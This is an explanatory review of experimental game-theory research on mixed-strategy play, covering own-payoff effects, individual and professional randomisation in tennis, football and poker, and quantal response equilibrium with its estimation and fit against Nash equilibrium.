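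Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six language models the same game, with hypothetical dollar payoffs in the same proportions as Goeree and Holt's. When the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies at the highest payoff, much like the human subjects who played once.

### Confusion, one-shot play and concern for the other player

Confusion, the most obvious explanation, does not fit the results of Goeree and Holt's three games. Subjects who did not understand the payoffs and chose at random would have split about evenly in all three, and confused column players would not have switched from mostly Right to mostly Left when the row player's payoff changed.

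A more plausible, narrower mistake is that row players might look only at their own payoffs and assume the opponent plays each action half the time. This fits Goeree and Holt's row players almost perfectly, but not Ochs's. When X is 4, Up earns 2 on average against such an opponent and Down earns 0.5, so players who reasoned this way and reliably chose the better action would have chosen Up every time. Ochs's row players chose it 56% of the time. Friedman and Ward's row players did not expect 50–50 play either, since their beliefs about the column players were only slightly too close to 50–50.

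Playing only once clearly matters more. Someone who will never face the same opponents again doesn't have to worry about them exploiting a pattern in their choices, and can take the action that looks better. This may be why 96% of Goeree and Holt's row players chose Top, while in the repeated experiments that Leng and colleagues summarise the figure was about 59 to 64%. Learning from results can't fully explain the gap, because the Chinese subjects were already far from 96% in the first round. Leng and colleagues think the prospect of many rounds may itself encourage people to mix.

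Repetition does not remove the effect, though. In Ochs's game with X at 4, the share of Up rose from 52.7% to 61.0% over the first 48 rounds. If the effect were only a beginner's mistake, it should have shrunk.

Concern for the other player's earnings is a more serious rival explanation. When V rises from 80 to 320, the column player's own payoffs stay the same, but a column player who cares about the row player now has a reason to play Left against Top, which costs the column player 40 cents and gives the row player an extra 280. To keep such a column player indifferent, row players have to choose Top more than half the time. The apparent own-payoff effect could therefore be an ordinary Nash equilibrium between slightly generous players.

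Suppose that each player values a cent earned by the opponent at a cents of their own. In the high-payoff game the equilibrium becomes:

Probability of Top: (1 − a)/(2 − 8a)

Probability of Left: (1 − a)/(8 − 2a)

With a at 0, these give the usual 50% and 12.5%. With a at 0.138, they give 96% and 11%, compared with the observed 96% and 16%. The same value of a also fits the low-payoff game well. If the column player chooses Left, a row player who switches from Bottom to Top gains 4 cents and costs the opponent 40. Bottom is therefore always better for a row player who values the opponent's cents at more than a tenth of their own, and column players respond with Left. The observed figures were 92% Bottom and 80% Left. In the symmetric game, generosity doesn't change the 50–50 prediction.

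This is an impressive fit for a single parameter, but it depends on choosing a very precisely. If a is 0.1, the predicted share of Top in the high-payoff game is only 75%. If a is above one-seventh (about 0.143), column players prefer Left even when they are certain that the row player will choose Top, so the predicted outcome is always Top and Left. In fact, 84% of column players chose Right.

The Chinese results point the other way. Leng and colleagues could match them only by assuming spite, meaning that players dislike their opponents' earnings. In a quantal response model, the spite weight had to be 0.2 for the low-payoff game and 1.2 for the high-payoff game. At 1.2, people would mind a cent going to their opponent more than they would enjoy a cent of their own. It is hard to believe that the same subjects were mildly spiteful in one game and extremely spiteful in the other.

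Ochs's results are hard to explain by either generosity or spite. In the X = 4 game, when Turocy converts points into money, a column player's point is worth four times a row player's. If everyone has the same a, the equilibrium probability of Up is (4 − a)/(8 − 5a), and that of Left is (1 − 4a)/(5 − 8a). At a = 0, these are 50% and 20%. Mild generosity raises Up and lowers Left, while spite does the opposite. Ochs's subjects chose both more often than that, with Up at 56% and Left at 35%, so no single value of a can account for both.

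## Do individual players, including professionals, randomise as the theory says?

Group averages like O'Neill's can match the equilibrium even if no individual mixes. But his subjects faced the same partner for 105 rounds, and a partner would soon notice if a player always or never played a certain card, so the theory has to hold for each player separately.

### O'Neill's players one at a time

Walker and Wooders list how often each of O'Neill's fifty players showed the joker. The row players averaged 36.2%, but individual players could be far from that average. Two of them, who together also averaged 36.2%, showed it 18.1% and 54.3% of the time. A player who followed the equilibrium for 105 rounds would very probably show the joker in 30% to 50% of them. About two in fifty such players would fall outside that range by chance, but fourteen of O'Neill's did.

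The most extreme case was a column player who showed the joker 72% of the time. The row player wins when both show jokers, so this habit was easy to exploit. Their opponent won 83% of rounds with the joker and only 21% with the number cards, but showed the joker a third of the time and won 44 rounds. Showing it every time would have won 76 rounds if the column player had not reacted.

The joker's win rate differed significantly from that of the number cards for ten of the fifty players, whereas chance would produce only two or three such cases. Fifteen players failed the runs test, thirteen because they switched too often between the joker and the number cards and two because they switched too rarely.

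In their earlier reanalysis of the same data, Brown and Rosenthal found strong evidence that players' choices depended on their own earlier ones (serial correlation), and that several players responded significantly to their opponents' past moves. They concluded that the players did not believe they were facing equilibrium play, since the past moves of someone who chooses independently every time don't help predict the next one. Because choices were serially correlated, past moves did contain useful information, though some players used it poorly. Brown and Rosenthal also found no evidence that play came closer to equilibrium as the players gained experience.

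Psychologists have long known that people who try to imitate chance alternate too much and avoid long runs, but this difficulty can't be the whole explanation for players' departures from equilibrium. In *Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis*, Shachat (2002) let subjects in O'Neill's game state the mixtures they wanted to play, and these intended mixtures were not the equilibrium ones either. Ochs's subjects could also set their own proportions, and they too missed the equilibrium.

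### Playing against a computer

In the experiment where Shachat and colleagues secretly replaced people's partners with a computer playing the equilibrium mixture, half of the sixty subjects played this game, with payoffs in tokens worth ten cents each:

| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Left | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses Right | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

The computer chose Left two-thirds of the time, so a human row player could expect:

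Left: 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 of a token

Right: 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 of a token

Every mixture of the two therefore earns the same. The flat-payoff objection to such experiments is that players lose nothing by deviating, so they have no financial reason to avoid it.

Most subjects did deviate from the equilibrium frequencies. Shachat and Swarthout (2008), in *How do people play against Nash opponents*, tested each person's last 100 choices and rejected those frequencies for 41 of the 60 subjects. In the game above, they rejected them for six of the 15 row players and 14 of the 15 column players. Twenty-six of the 60 also failed a runs test, 22 of them because they switched too rarely, whereas people usually switch too often. Shachat and colleagues estimated from the same data that in the long run, subjects in this game would spend more than 30% of their time repeating a single action and less than 17% playing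 the equilibrium mixture.

This behaviour counts against the idea that players keep to an equilibrium once their opponents have reached it. It did not lower the subjects' average payoffs, though, so it is not evidence that they played badly.

Between human players too, payoffs can barely depend on how a player plays. O'Neill's column players showed the joker 42.6% of the time, only slightly too often. The best response to the average column player was to show the joker in every round, which would have won 42.6% of rounds instead of the row players' actual 41.0%. The gain would have been less than two wins in 105 rounds, worth about eight cents. However, the row player whose opponent showed the joker 72% of the time earned only $2.20 and missed about 32 more wins, worth $1.60. Small potential gains can explain why players tolerate small imbalances, but not why this player missed such a large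 one.

Levitt and colleagues tried to give people a reason to play the equilibrium by programming a computer to punish departures from it. The computer played the equilibrium for 15 rounds, then began to predict the person's next move from earlier ones and gradually gave more weight to the best reply. Twenty-one poker players recruited at the 2006 World Series of Poker played against it after reading a warning that it would take advantage of deviations.

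The poker players' play was still inconsistent with equilibrium. They won 49.6% of rounds in Hide and Seek and 48.5% in O'Neill's game. Equilibrium play would have won 50%, since each player spent half the rounds in each role. The shortfall is one or two wins in 150 rounds, so even here departing from equilibrium had little effect on payoffs.

Another 13 poker players faced a computer that chose all its actions equally often, a strategy they could exploit. In O'Neill's game, twelve of them beat the computer, and on average they won 57.5% of rounds. They could have won 62.5% by always showing the joker in one role and never showing it in the other. They exploited the computer less in Hide and Seek, where they won only 50.9% of rounds, again less than they could have.

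### Tennis

Professional athletes provide a more favourable test of the theory than laboratory subjects, because they play for large sums and have practised for years, while laboratory subjects play for small sums and have an hour or so to learn an unfamiliar game.

Walker and Wooders collected data from ten long tennis matches between leading male players, played between 1974 and 1997. They divided each match into four "point games", by server and side of the court, because a server's chances may differ between the two sides. The server's win rates to the left and right differed significantly at the 5% level in only one of the 40 point games, while chance alone would produce about two such cases. The exception was Pete Sampras serving to Andre Agassi in 1995, when he won 61% of points serving left and 85% serving right. The 40 point games taken together also showed no sign of unequal win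 rates. If the rates were equal, chance would produce differences at least this large 85% of the time.

The order of the serves fitted the theory less well. Five of the 40 sequences failed the runs test, and overall the servers switched sides too often. O'Neill's subjects showed the same tendency more strongly.

The predicted frequencies remain untested because nobody can observe the payoffs of a real point. Equal win rates depend on the receiver's mix, so a server could have them even while serving left nine times in ten. Researchers can therefore test the server's own play only by looking at the order of the serves.

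Ten matches could also be too few to detect moderate errors. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, used ball-tracking records of 465,262 serves from more than 3,000 matches. They showed that one of Walker and Wooders's tests is unreliable in a sample with so many matches, and devised a replacement. The new test includes a random draw, so its result can vary from run to run, and they ran it 10,000 times on each set of data. The table gives the percentage of runs that rejected equal win rates at the 5% level.

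| Data | Runs that rejected equal win rates |
|---|---|
| Men, first serves | 0.01% |
| Men, second serves | 2.6% |
| Women, first serves | 44.7% |
| Women, second serves | 16.0% |
| O'Neill's card players | 100% |

The men's win rates fit the theory very well. The women's first serves are borderline, but they are still far closer to equilibrium than the choices of O'Neill's subjects, who made only 5,250 choices in total.

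Among women, the server's win rates were consistent with equilibrium when the receiver was in the higher-ranked half of the sample, but the test decisively rejected equal win rates when the receiver was in the lower-ranked half. For men, win rates were consistent with equilibrium in both halves. Gauriot and colleagues conjecture that men and women differ because men serve faster. Men's first serves average 160 kilometres an hour, against 135 for women, and are twice as likely to be aces, which the receiver fails to touch. A man who covers the wrong side too often may lose so many points that he never reaches a major tournament, while a woman can make up for it later in the rally.

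With this much data, the test can detect small errors. Gauriot and colleagues simulated 7,000 point games, about as many as the men's data contain, in which the receiver should cover left 66.7% of the time. When the simulated receivers covered left 65% of the time, the test detected the error in 85% of trials. But all the simulated receivers made the same error. Real players err in both directions, and the test is much less sensitive to errors that offset one another.

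Both sexes switched serve direction too often, women more than men. Gauriot and colleagues estimate that, among players who serve to each side equally often overall, a man would serve right again 42% of the time after a serve to the right, and a woman 34%. Higher-ranked men came closer to independence, but ranking made no difference among women.

### The case against equilibrium in tennis

Anderson and colleagues dispute the favourable findings on tennis. They used volunteers' point-by-point records to study ten pairings among six former world number ones, such as Roger Federer serving to Rafael Nadal. They counted serves at the receiver's body as a third direction. They also allowed a server's chances to depend on where the previous two first serves had gone, a dependence they call muscle memory. For example, a server might find it easier to hit the same spot twice, or the receiver might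 be better prepared the second time.

If muscle memory exists, each serve slightly changes the payoffs of the next, so the equilibrium probabilities change too. Equilibrium then no longer requires serves to be independent, and the sequence can show a pattern even when both players are mixing correctly. The excess switching that Walker and Wooders, and also Gauriot and colleagues, found would not necessarily count against the theory.

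But with muscle memory, the theory requires all three serve directions to be equally good after every possible sequence of recent serves, not just on average. Anderson and colleagues rejected this for nine of the ten pairings, but when they left muscle memory out of the calculation, they rejected equal win rates for only two.

The two sets of findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. A server's left and right serves may win equally often over a whole match even if the left serve is better after some sequences and the right serve after others. Pooling the serves hides these differences, much as pooling O'Neill's subjects hid the differences between individuals.

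Small errors can matter a lot in tennis because of the scoring. If a server's chance of winning each point rises from 50% to 55%, the chance of winning the game rises from 50% to about 62%. Anderson and colleagues calculate that Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by always serving in the best direction.

There are good reasons to doubt so large a gain. The calculation assumes that Djokovic would keep receiving serves exactly as before, but Anderson and colleagues expect a receiver to adapt to such a predictable strategy. They also had limited data from which to estimate Nadal's chances for 298 combinations of score and recent serves. Some directions will look better than they are by luck, so the estimated gain from always picking the best-looking one will tend to be too large. Anderson and colleagues checked for this by varying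 the estimates within their margins of error, and found that the improved strategies still won significantly more often. The evidence that elite servers miss some opportunities is therefore fairly strong, but the estimate of a 20-point gain is much less certain.

### Footballers and poker players in the laboratory

Penalty kicks in football resemble tennis serves. The kicker picks a side, and the goalkeeper has to commit at about the same moment. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, reported that players were equally successful with each choice and that their choices were serially independent. According to Gauriot and colleagues, he studied 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers, each involved in at least 30 penalties, and rejected equal scoring rates for only two kickers. They object that a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time. Each penalty is then a slightly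 different game, whereas a tennis player serves to the same opponent dozens of times in a match.

Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij then tested whether this skill carries over to the laboratory. Their experiment, as summarised by Levitt and colleagues, used Spanish professional footballers and amateurs. The players faced each other for 200 rounds, always in the same role. One game was two-by-two, with payoffs based on the success rates of real penalty kicks, and the other was O'Neill's. In O'Neill's game the professionals chose the equivalent of the joker 39.8% of the time and the other three cards 20.0%, 19.8% and 20.4%. Only about 5% of individual players differed significantly from equilibrium, as many as chance would produce, and the players' choices appeared to be serially independent.

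This fit may be too good. Levitt and colleagues calculate that averages this close to equilibrium would occur only one time in ten, even if every professional had followed the equilibrium strategy. In the two-by-two game, no footballer missed the equilibrium frequencies by more than five percentage points. Over 200 rounds, a player who chose independently with the right probabilities would miss by more than that about one time in seven, and in a group of twenty such players, at least one would do so about 95% of the time. Players who keep a rough count and correct any imbalance could produce frequencies very close to equilibrium, but their choices would not be independent. John Wooders reanalysed the data in 2010 and argued that they were inconsistent with equilibrium, according to a paper he co-wrote with Gauriot and others.

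Levitt and colleagues then ran similar games with several new groups. The subjects who played against human opponents included 46 students, 96 poker players and 32 people, nearly all professional players, from three American football clubs. Each person played 75 rounds in each role. Students earned 25 cents for a win and poker players a dollar.

In Hide and Seek, the poker players chose red 56% of the time, which was further from the equilibrium rate of two-thirds than the students' rate was. In both groups, more than half the individuals differed significantly from equilibrium. Poker players make their living partly by being unpredictable, so if professional experience carried over to simple laboratory games, they should have done better than the students.

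The footballers played only O'Neill's game. Their averages were within a few points of equilibrium, though slightly further from it than the students' and poker players'. Individual footballers were much further off. As row players, 63% missed the equilibrium frequency of at least one card by more than ten percentage points, and as column players, 25% did. Short sessions account for some of this. Over 75 rounds, about 15% of players following the equilibrium exactly would miss by that much by chance, compared with fewer than 1% over the 200 rounds that the Spanish players had. The 63% for row players is far above the 15% expected by chance, while the 25% for column players is only somewhat above it.

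Levitt and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that professionals can't transfer their skill at randomising to an unfamiliar setting. They asked 12 of the footballers whether the card game reminded them of any other game, and none mentioned penalty kicks. When they asked the other 20 directly about penalties, five said the two were comparable and nine said somewhat comparable. But some of these players may have had little skill to transfer. Few professionals take penalties in matches, and 44% of those who described their approach said they always did the same thing, such as kicking to the left.

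The disagreement with the Spanish results remains unresolved. The Americans played against teammates in their locker rooms, with no screen to hide the backs of their cards, and they knew how many rounds there would be. Their sessions were also shorter, and they changed roles halfway through. Levitt and colleagues acknowledge that any of these differences might matter. Their results still show that professional experience is not enough by itself to produce equilibrium play in the laboratory.

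### Teams of two

Professional athletes also have coaches and analysts to point out their habits, which Okano suggests may partly explain why they do well. To test this idea, Okano compared individuals with two-person teams playing O'Neill's game in Tokyo. There were 18 matches between individuals and 18 between teams, whose members could talk before each choice.

Teams and individuals both came close to equilibrium on average, but each team's frequencies were consistently near the prediction, while those of individuals strayed further. Only the teams won equally often with each colour. Okano found that more individuals than teams used all four colours equally often, which gave their opponents an imbalance to exploit. The teams' choices were still serially correlated, however, so talking did not make them random.

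Teams no longer had an advantage in a harder game. Okano (2017), in *Team vs. Individual, Hypothesis Testing vs. Model Selection, and the Minimax Model*, had 28 pairs of teams and 20 pairs of individuals play a game with five actions for 120 rounds. The table gives the percentage of teams or individuals in each role whose action frequencies differed significantly from equilibrium; about 5% would be expected to by chance.

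| | Teams, first 60 rounds | Teams, last 60 rounds | Individuals, first 60 rounds | Individuals, last 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 3.6% | 10.7% | 15% | 15% |
| Second player | 14.3% | 17.9% | 20% | 15% |

The teams began closer to equilibrium than the individuals but moved away from it with experience. By the second half, they did about as badly as the individuals.

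## How does quantal response equilibrium turn noise into a different prediction?

Quantal response equilibrium accounts for how players respond to each other's errors, rather than just adding scatter around the Nash prediction. The column player's errors change how much each of the row player's actions earns, so the row player should respond to them, and that response changes what is best for the column player. The equilibrium is the point where these adjustments balance, and it can be far from the Nash equilibrium.

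### From payoffs to probabilities

In Ochs's game with X at 9, Up earns the row player 9 if the column player chooses Left. As before, p is the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. The expected payoffs, as in the Nash calculation, are 9q for Up, 1 − q for Down, 1 − p for Left and p for Right.

A Nash player always takes the action with the higher expected payoff. A logit player only tends to, according to this rule:

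Probability of Up = exp(λ × payoff of Up) / [exp(λ × payoff of Up) + exp(λ × payoff of Down)]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the numerator simplifies the formula to 1/(1 + exp(−λ × D)), where D is the payoff of Up minus the payoff of Down. Only the difference between the payoffs matters. The number λ is the player's precision. With λ at 1, a player chooses the better action 73% of the time when its payoff is higher by 1, but only 52.5% of the time when its payoff is higher by 0.1. Players therefore make an error less often when it would lose them more. Raising λ to 5.38 increases the 73% to 99.5%.

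Some researchers, including Goeree and colleagues in their work on risk aversion, divide the payoffs by an error parameter μ = 1/λ instead of multiplying them by λ. A μ of 0.2 is therefore equivalent to a λ of 5.

The remaining step links the two players. Each one's expected payoffs depend on the other's probabilities, so both of these equations must hold at once:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(10q − 1)))

q = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p)))

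A pair of probabilities that satisfies both is a logit quantal response equilibrium. In this equilibrium, players make errors when choosing but correctly judge how often their opponent will choose each action. Assuming such accurate beliefs is a strong assumption, and it did not hold for the column players whose beliefs Friedman and Ward recorded.

The equations rarely have a neat solution, but Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, give one for the game with X at 4. When λ is about 2.14, p is exactly 5/7 and q is 2/7. At those probabilities, Up earns 8/7 and Down earns 5/7, so the row player gains 3/7 by choosing Up, and the column player gains the same amount by choosing Right. With this λ, an advantage of 3/7 leads a player to choose the better action with probability 5/7 and the worse one with probability 2/7, which matches p and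 q.

### Where the logit rule comes from

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to the psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce. The idea grew out of experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger. They were usually right when the difference was large and erratic when it was small.

Luce's simplest rule makes the probability of each choice proportional to its strength. If strength is measured by payoff, an action worth 3 is chosen three times as often as one worth 1. This doesn't work with negative payoffs. Adding the same amount to every payoff also changes the probabilities, even though it gives players no reason to act differently.

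The logit rule avoids both problems. Luce derived it from two axioms. The first is that adding a constant to every payoff leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only payoff differences can matter. The second is that the odds between two actions don't depend on the payoff of any third, so the odds of A against C equal the odds of A against B multiplied by the odds of B against C. Payoff differences add along this chain while the odds multiply, so the odds must be an exponential function of the payoff difference.

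The same formula describes players who never make a mistake. Suppose each action's payoff includes a small random amount that only the player knows, such as a passing preference for one button. The player always picks the action with the higher total, but an observer who can't see the random amounts can predict the choice only as a probability. If the amounts are drawn independently from the bell-like double exponential distribution, the probabilities follow the logit rule exactly. Normally distributed amounts give a very similar rule called probit.

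John Harsanyi had already added private payoff shocks like these to games in 1973. He showed that as the shocks shrink towards zero, the players' choices approach a mixed-strategy equilibrium, even though no player deliberately randomises. Quantal response equilibrium keeps the shocks, which *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) describes as "not removed in some limit". An experimenter can't tell from choice frequencies alone whether the noise comes from mistakes or from hidden preferences.

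McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended this theory of individual choice to games by requiring each player's noisy choices to be a response to the other's. They proved that at least one such equilibrium always exists, and showed that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes. In games with several Nash equilibria, the model generally selects one of them. They also fitted the model to existing experimental data, including O'Neill's and Ochs's.

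### Solving Ochs's game

When λ is 1, repeated substitution solves the two equations. If we first suppose that the column player chooses Left half the time, the first equation gives p = 98%. Putting that into the second gives q = 28%, which lowers p to 85%, which raises q to 33%. The changes get smaller with each step, and the values settle at about p = 89% and q = 31%.

Repeated substitution fails at λ = 5.38. If we start from q = 50%, p jumps to almost 100%, q falls to 0.5%, p falls to 0.6%, and q jumps to 99.5%. The values keep cycling, like the tennis players who always switch to their best response. Turocy tells researchers not to use repeated substitution at all. His software starts at λ = 0, where the solution is known, and follows the solution as λ changes.

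For a two-by-two game, trial and error also works. Guess q, calculate p from it, and then see what q the column player would choose in response:

| Guess for q | Resulting p | Column player's response | Guess is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 50% | too low |
| 13% | 83% | 3% | too high |
| 11.5% | 69% | 11.3% | very slightly too high |

The solution is therefore about p = 69% and q = 11.5%. Repeating the calculation for other values of λ gives the full path of predictions:

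| Precision λ | Up (p) | Left (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 2 | 86% | 19% |
| 5.38 | 69% | 11.5% |
| 20 | 55% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 51% | 10.0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 10% |

At λ = 0, payoffs have no influence and both players choose each action half the time. As λ grows and noise shrinks, q falls steadily towards its Nash value of 10%. But the row player's frequency, p, first rises from 50% to almost 90%, when λ is slightly above 1, and then returns to its Nash value of 50%.

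The row player is indifferent only if the column player chooses Left exactly 10% of the time. A column player who makes errors will choose Left more often than that, and a row player who has chosen Up gains a lot from those errors. When the column player chooses Left 31% of the time, Up earns 2.8 on average and Down only 0.7. So the row player favours Up, and the advantage of Up grows as the column player becomes noisier.

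The column player responds by choosing Right more often, but only as far as the payoffs justify. A logit player chooses Left less than half the time (q < 50%) only if Right pays more, and Right pays more only if the row player chooses Up more than half the time (p > 50%). At very high precision, a tiny payoff advantage for Right keeps q near 10%, so p has to be only slightly above 50%.

This also rules out any solution with p below 50%. If p were below 50%, Left would be the better action for the column player, who would choose it more than half the time. Up would then be much better for the row player, who would also choose it more than half the time, contradicting the assumption.

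The model predicts an own-payoff effect in Ochs's games when precision is held constant across them. At λ = 1, the predicted share of Up is 50% when X is 1, 72% when X is 4 and 89% when X is 9. The predicted share of Left falls from 50% to 39% and then 31%.

### Noise that nobody responds to

The noisy Nash model is a useful comparison because it also allows for random errors but leaves out the players' responses to them. Each player follows the Nash probabilities with some fixed chance g and otherwise chooses uniformly at random. In the game with X at 9, this gives:

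p = 0.5g + 0.5(1 − g) = 0.5

q = 0.1g + 0.5(1 − g) = 0.5 − 0.4g

With g at about 0.47, the column player chooses Left 31% of the time, the same as in the logit equilibrium at λ = 1. But the row player still chooses Up 50% of the time, as with every other value of g, even though Up now earns four times as much as Down.

Noisy Nash therefore can't produce an own-payoff effect for the row player in any of Ochs's games. It also assumes that a player who stops following the equilibrium is as likely to make a disastrous choice as a harmless one, whereas logit players are less likely to make an error the more it lowers their expected payoff.

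### Raising the stakes

Suppose an experimenter multiplies all of the row player's payoffs by four. The advantage of Up over Down becomes 4(10q − 1), so the first equation becomes:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−4λ(10q − 1)))

This is the equation for a player with the original payoffs and a precision of 4λ, and the same is true for the column player. The Nash equilibrium doesn't change, because two payoffs that were equal are still equal when both are four times as large. The two theories therefore predict different effects from scaling all the payoffs, which an experiment can test.

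For the game with X at 9 and λ at 1, the predictions are:

| Change in payoffs | Up (p) | Left (q) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 31% |
| Row player's payoffs multiplied by four | 99.9% | 27% |
| Column player's payoffs multiplied by four | 69% | 18% |
| Both players' payoffs multiplied by four | 74% | 13% |
| Nash equilibrium in all four cases | 50% | 10% |

Higher stakes do not always bring play closer to Nash equilibrium. When only the row player's stakes rise, the row player moves further from it, because they now respond almost perfectly to an opponent who still makes frequent errors, and the best response to those errors is Up. Raising the column player's stakes does more to bring the row player's frequency of Up closer to equilibrium, because it removes the errors that made Up attractive.

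The prediction depends on the logit form and on λ staying the same when the stakes change. Goeree and colleagues point out in their 2018 article that a version of Luce's original rule that raises payoffs to a power depends on the ratio between payoffs. Under that version, multiplying all payoffs by four would have no effect.

### Estimating λ

Nothing in the theory says what λ should be, so researchers estimate it from the choices. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which means picking the value that gives the observed choices the highest probability. For each candidate λ, the researcher solves the equations for p and q and then calculates the log-likelihood:

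log L = (number of Ups) × log p + (number of Downs) × log(1 − p) + (number of Lefts) × log q + (number of Rights) × log(1 − q)

The first 16 rounds of Ochs's game with X at 4 provide an example. With eight players in each role allocating ten plays a round, there were 1,280 plays per role. McKelvey and Palfrey first converted the points into US cents at 1982 prices. A point was worth about 0.28 cents to a row player and 1.11 cents to a column player, so the equations become:

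p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.2785λ(5q − 1)))

q = 1/(1 + exp(−1.1141λ(1 − 2p)))

The log-likelihood is highest when λ is about 1.85:

| λ, per 1982 cent | Up (p) | Left (q) | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin tosses) | 50% | 50% | −1,774 |
| 1 | 59% | 45% | −1,755 |
| 1.85 | 62% | 38% | −1,748 |
| 3.31 | 61% | 30% | −1,759 |
| Infinite (Nash) | 50% | 20% | −1,822 |
| Observed | 52.7% | 36.6% | |

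Even at the best fit, the predicted frequency of Up is nine percentage points too high. The model has a single parameter to fit both players' frequencies, and changing it can only produce pairs of frequencies that solve the equilibrium equations.

Turocy reproduced McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate of λ for these rounds, but got a log-likelihood of −2,796 instead of their −1,747 and could not explain the gap. It probably arose because he entered 2,048 plays for each role. With 1,280, the calculation comes within a point of McKelvey and Palfrey's figure.

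Estimates of λ from small samples can be very imprecise. Turocy simulated 100 experiments with 50 plays in each role, in which the players followed a logit equilibrium with λ = 1.5. The estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2, and only half fell between 1.05 and 1.88.

The estimate of λ also depends on the estimation method. Solving the equations is slow for large games, so many researchers use a shortcut that Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed in 2005. They calculate each action's expected payoff from the opponents' observed frequencies, then find the λ that best explains the choices given those payoffs. Both methods give the same answer if the data fit a logit equilibrium exactly, but in practice the estimates can differ widely. For the first 16 rounds of Ochs's game, Bland and Turocy estimate λ at 1.01 with the shortcut and 1.86 with the full method.

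For the last four rounds, the full method estimates an infinite λ, which is Nash equilibrium, while the shortcut estimates 0, which is choosing between the actions at random with equal probability. In those rounds row players favoured Down and column players favoured Right. Each action had the lower expected payoff at the observed frequencies, so the shortcut detects no response to payoffs. The full method selects the best-fitting point on the path of logit equilibria. Every point on that path has p at 50% or more, so the best fit is the Nash equilibrium. An infinite estimate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the players had stopped making errors.

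The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs, because λ multiplies a payoff inside the exponential. A precision of 1.85 with payoffs in cents is the same as 185 with payoffs in dollars. Ochs's points were worth different amounts to row and column players, so the same precision would be about 0.5 per point for row players and 2.1 for column players. Fitting a single λ to the payoffs in points would assume that a point mattered equally to both, and would give a different model.

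A λ estimate of 5 from one experiment and 0.5 from another therefore doesn't show that the first group was more careful, unless both researchers measured payoffs in the same units. Even then, Goeree and colleagues see no reason to expect a λ estimated in one experiment to predict well in another with different subjects and methods of payment. Predicted choice frequencies are a safer basis for comparing experiments because, unlike λ, they don't depend on the payoff units.

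## Does one noise parameter fit the data better than Nash equilibrium?

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the logit model to O'Neill's card game in 1995, and Turocy gives their estimate of λ as about 1.3 per 1982 cent. The slides *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)* set the resulting predictions beside the data:

| | Nash equilibrium | Quantal response | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row players, joker | 40% | 36.0% | 36.2% |
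| Row players, each number card | 20% | 21.3% | 20.3% to 22.1% |
| Column players, joker | 40% | 42.7% | 42.6% |
| Column players, each number card | 20% | 19.1% | 16.9% to 22.6% |

The joker predictions are almost exact, but the two theories never differ by more than four percentage points here. If we treat every choice as independent, moving from blind choice among the four cards to Nash equilibrium raises the log-likelihood by about 262 points. Moving from Nash to quantal response adds about 12, so Nash equilibrium shares nearly all of the model's success in this game.

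The 12 points reflect a difference in the models' predictions. The noisy Nash model predicts that both players use the joker less than 40% of the time, because random choice pulls the rate towards 25%. In the quantal response model, row players underuse the joker, which makes the column player's joker win more often. Column players therefore use it more than 40% of the time despite their own errors, as O'Neill's column players did.

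Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008), in *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, gave the row player two identical jokers. This lowers the quantal response prediction for the column player's joker to below 40%. Their subjects played the game once, and the column players chose the joker 38% of the time. There were at most 74 subjects, and so at most 37 column players, and with a sample that small, 38% is too close to 40% to be strong evidence for the prediction.

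### Ochs's data, block by block

Ochs's game with X at 4 separates the theories better, because Nash equilibrium fixes the share of Up at 50% and every logit equilibrium puts it at 50% or higher. McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ separately for each block of rounds, and Bland and Turocy reproduced their fits:

| Rounds | Observed Up, Left | Fitted Up, Left | λ, per 1982 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7%, 36.6% | 61.5%, 38.3% | 1.85 |
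| 17–32 | 57.3%, 39.3% | 61.0%, 40.5% | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 61.0%, 30.2% | 61.4%, 30.1% | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 45.5%, 28.5% | 50.0%, 20.0% | Infinite |

In rounds 33 to 48, one parameter reproduces both frequencies almost perfectly, which is the best evidence for the model in Ochs's data. The fit is poorer at the start and in the last four rounds.

The log-likelihoods, calculated from these frequencies with 80 plays per round in each role, are:

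| Rounds | Quantal response | Noisy Nash | Nash | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | −1,748 | −1,728 | −1,822 | −1,774 |
| 17–32 | −1,735 | −1,745 | −1,870 | −1,774 |
| 33–48 | −1,640 | −1,671 | −1,709 | −1,774 |
| 49–52 | −420 | −413 | −420 | −444 |

Quantal response fits much better than Nash equilibrium in the first three blocks, but in the first two, so does assuming that players choose at random with equal probability. Nash is easy to beat when column players choose Left nearly twice as often as it predicts. Noisy Nash, which also has one free parameter per block, fits better than quantal response in the first and last blocks and worse in the middle two. Over all 52 rounds, quantal response is only about 14 points ahead of noisy Nash.

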